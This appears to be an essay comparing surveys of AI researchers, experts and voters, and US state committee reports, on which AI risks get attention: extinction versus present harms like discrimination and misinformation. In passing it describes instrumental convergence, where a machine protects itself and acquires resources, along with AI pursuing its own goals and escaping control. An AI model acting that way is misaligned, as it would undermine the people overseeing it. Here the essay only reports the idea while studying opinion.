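Surveys can show whether the risks that get headlines are the ones researchers worry about most. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for the report *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represented the field.

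Concern about existential risk mostly did not crowd out researchers' other concerns. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% of researchers were concerned about misinformation, 65% about companies using personal data without consent and 59% about cybercrime. Karanam, who worked on the survey, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), although researchers who did not name it may still worry about it.

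Answers to other survey questions suggest that AI researchers are much more alarmed. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part because he thought such questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. In a smaller survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

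These answers are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, think somebody should work on it, and still name misinformation as the most pressing problem. But a funder who read only one of the surveys could get a very different view of what researchers want depending on which one it was.

Field's results also bear on the complaint that severe risks are neglected. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Ignorance may explain some of the lack of concern, but people who find the danger implausible may also never bother to read about it. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

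Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring competition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by making experts choose among risks. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. Each expert picked three of 24 risks as top concerns for the next five years. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received votes from 12.5% of them.

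| Risk | Share naming it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared view of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

No risk came near a majority, and the leading five don't divide into near-term and long-term. People already use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, and more capable systems could make both far worse. For 18 of the 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody took extra precautions. The definition of catastrophe was broad and included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues.

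Public opinion changes with the question too. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Respondents could agree without giving anything up or saying which other problems should receive less priority.

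Warnings about extinction seem to be poor at getting people to act. In a paper published by the Centre for Future Generations, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. If that holds more widely, warnings about extinction draw less public attention than other messages, and campaigners worried about advanced AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

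### What reaches lawmakers

Legislators and foundation boards, not the public, schedule hearings and award grants. Their time may be much more limited than the public's capacity for concern, so one AI issue could distract them from another even if opinion surveys never show that effect.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch argues that concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms. Official lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 left out the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating a warning about extinction. The tone did change, although the White House's 2016 report had already discussed superintelligent AI, if only to set it aside. A speech about extinction also does not show that officials spent less time on discrimination.

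Reports from US state committees on AI allow a better comparison. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined all 18 reports they could find and counted how many mentioned each risk at least once. They compared the results with 65 research documents on AI risk. Nearly all the committee reports date from 2023 or later, when warnings about extinction were already prominent.

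| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 48% | 0% |

Years of talk about runaway machines had evidently not pushed discrimination out of these reports. The figures do not clearly show the opposite either, that present-day harms crowded out long-term risks. No committee mentioned the central worry of the AI safety community, but the committees also said little about concentration of power and loss of autonomy, which matter a great deal to critics of present-day AI. They favoured risks that a state could address with a specific rule or test, whichever community had raised them. The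 research documents are an imperfect basis for comparison, because the people who compiled them chose works that set out to classify risks.

The reports cast some doubt on the claim that companies need talk of extinction to gain influence. None of the committees wrote about AI escaping control, yet companies evidently played a large part in their discussions. The committees often consulted industry and wrote about AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies and three from civic groups.

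The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), supported by the Future of Life Institute, reports on a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. They weighed safety against staying ahead of other countries rather than against fairness or privacy.

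An experiment could measure how lawmakers divide a fixed amount of time, which none of this evidence does. Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to American state legislators and found stories about its effects as persuasive as expert information. A similar study could give half the legislators a briefing on extinction and then ask all of them to divide ten days of hearings among AI bias, AI catastrophe, transport and housing. Any extra days for catastrophe would show distraction if they came out of the time for bias, but if they came out of transport, the critics would be wrong about which issue loses time.
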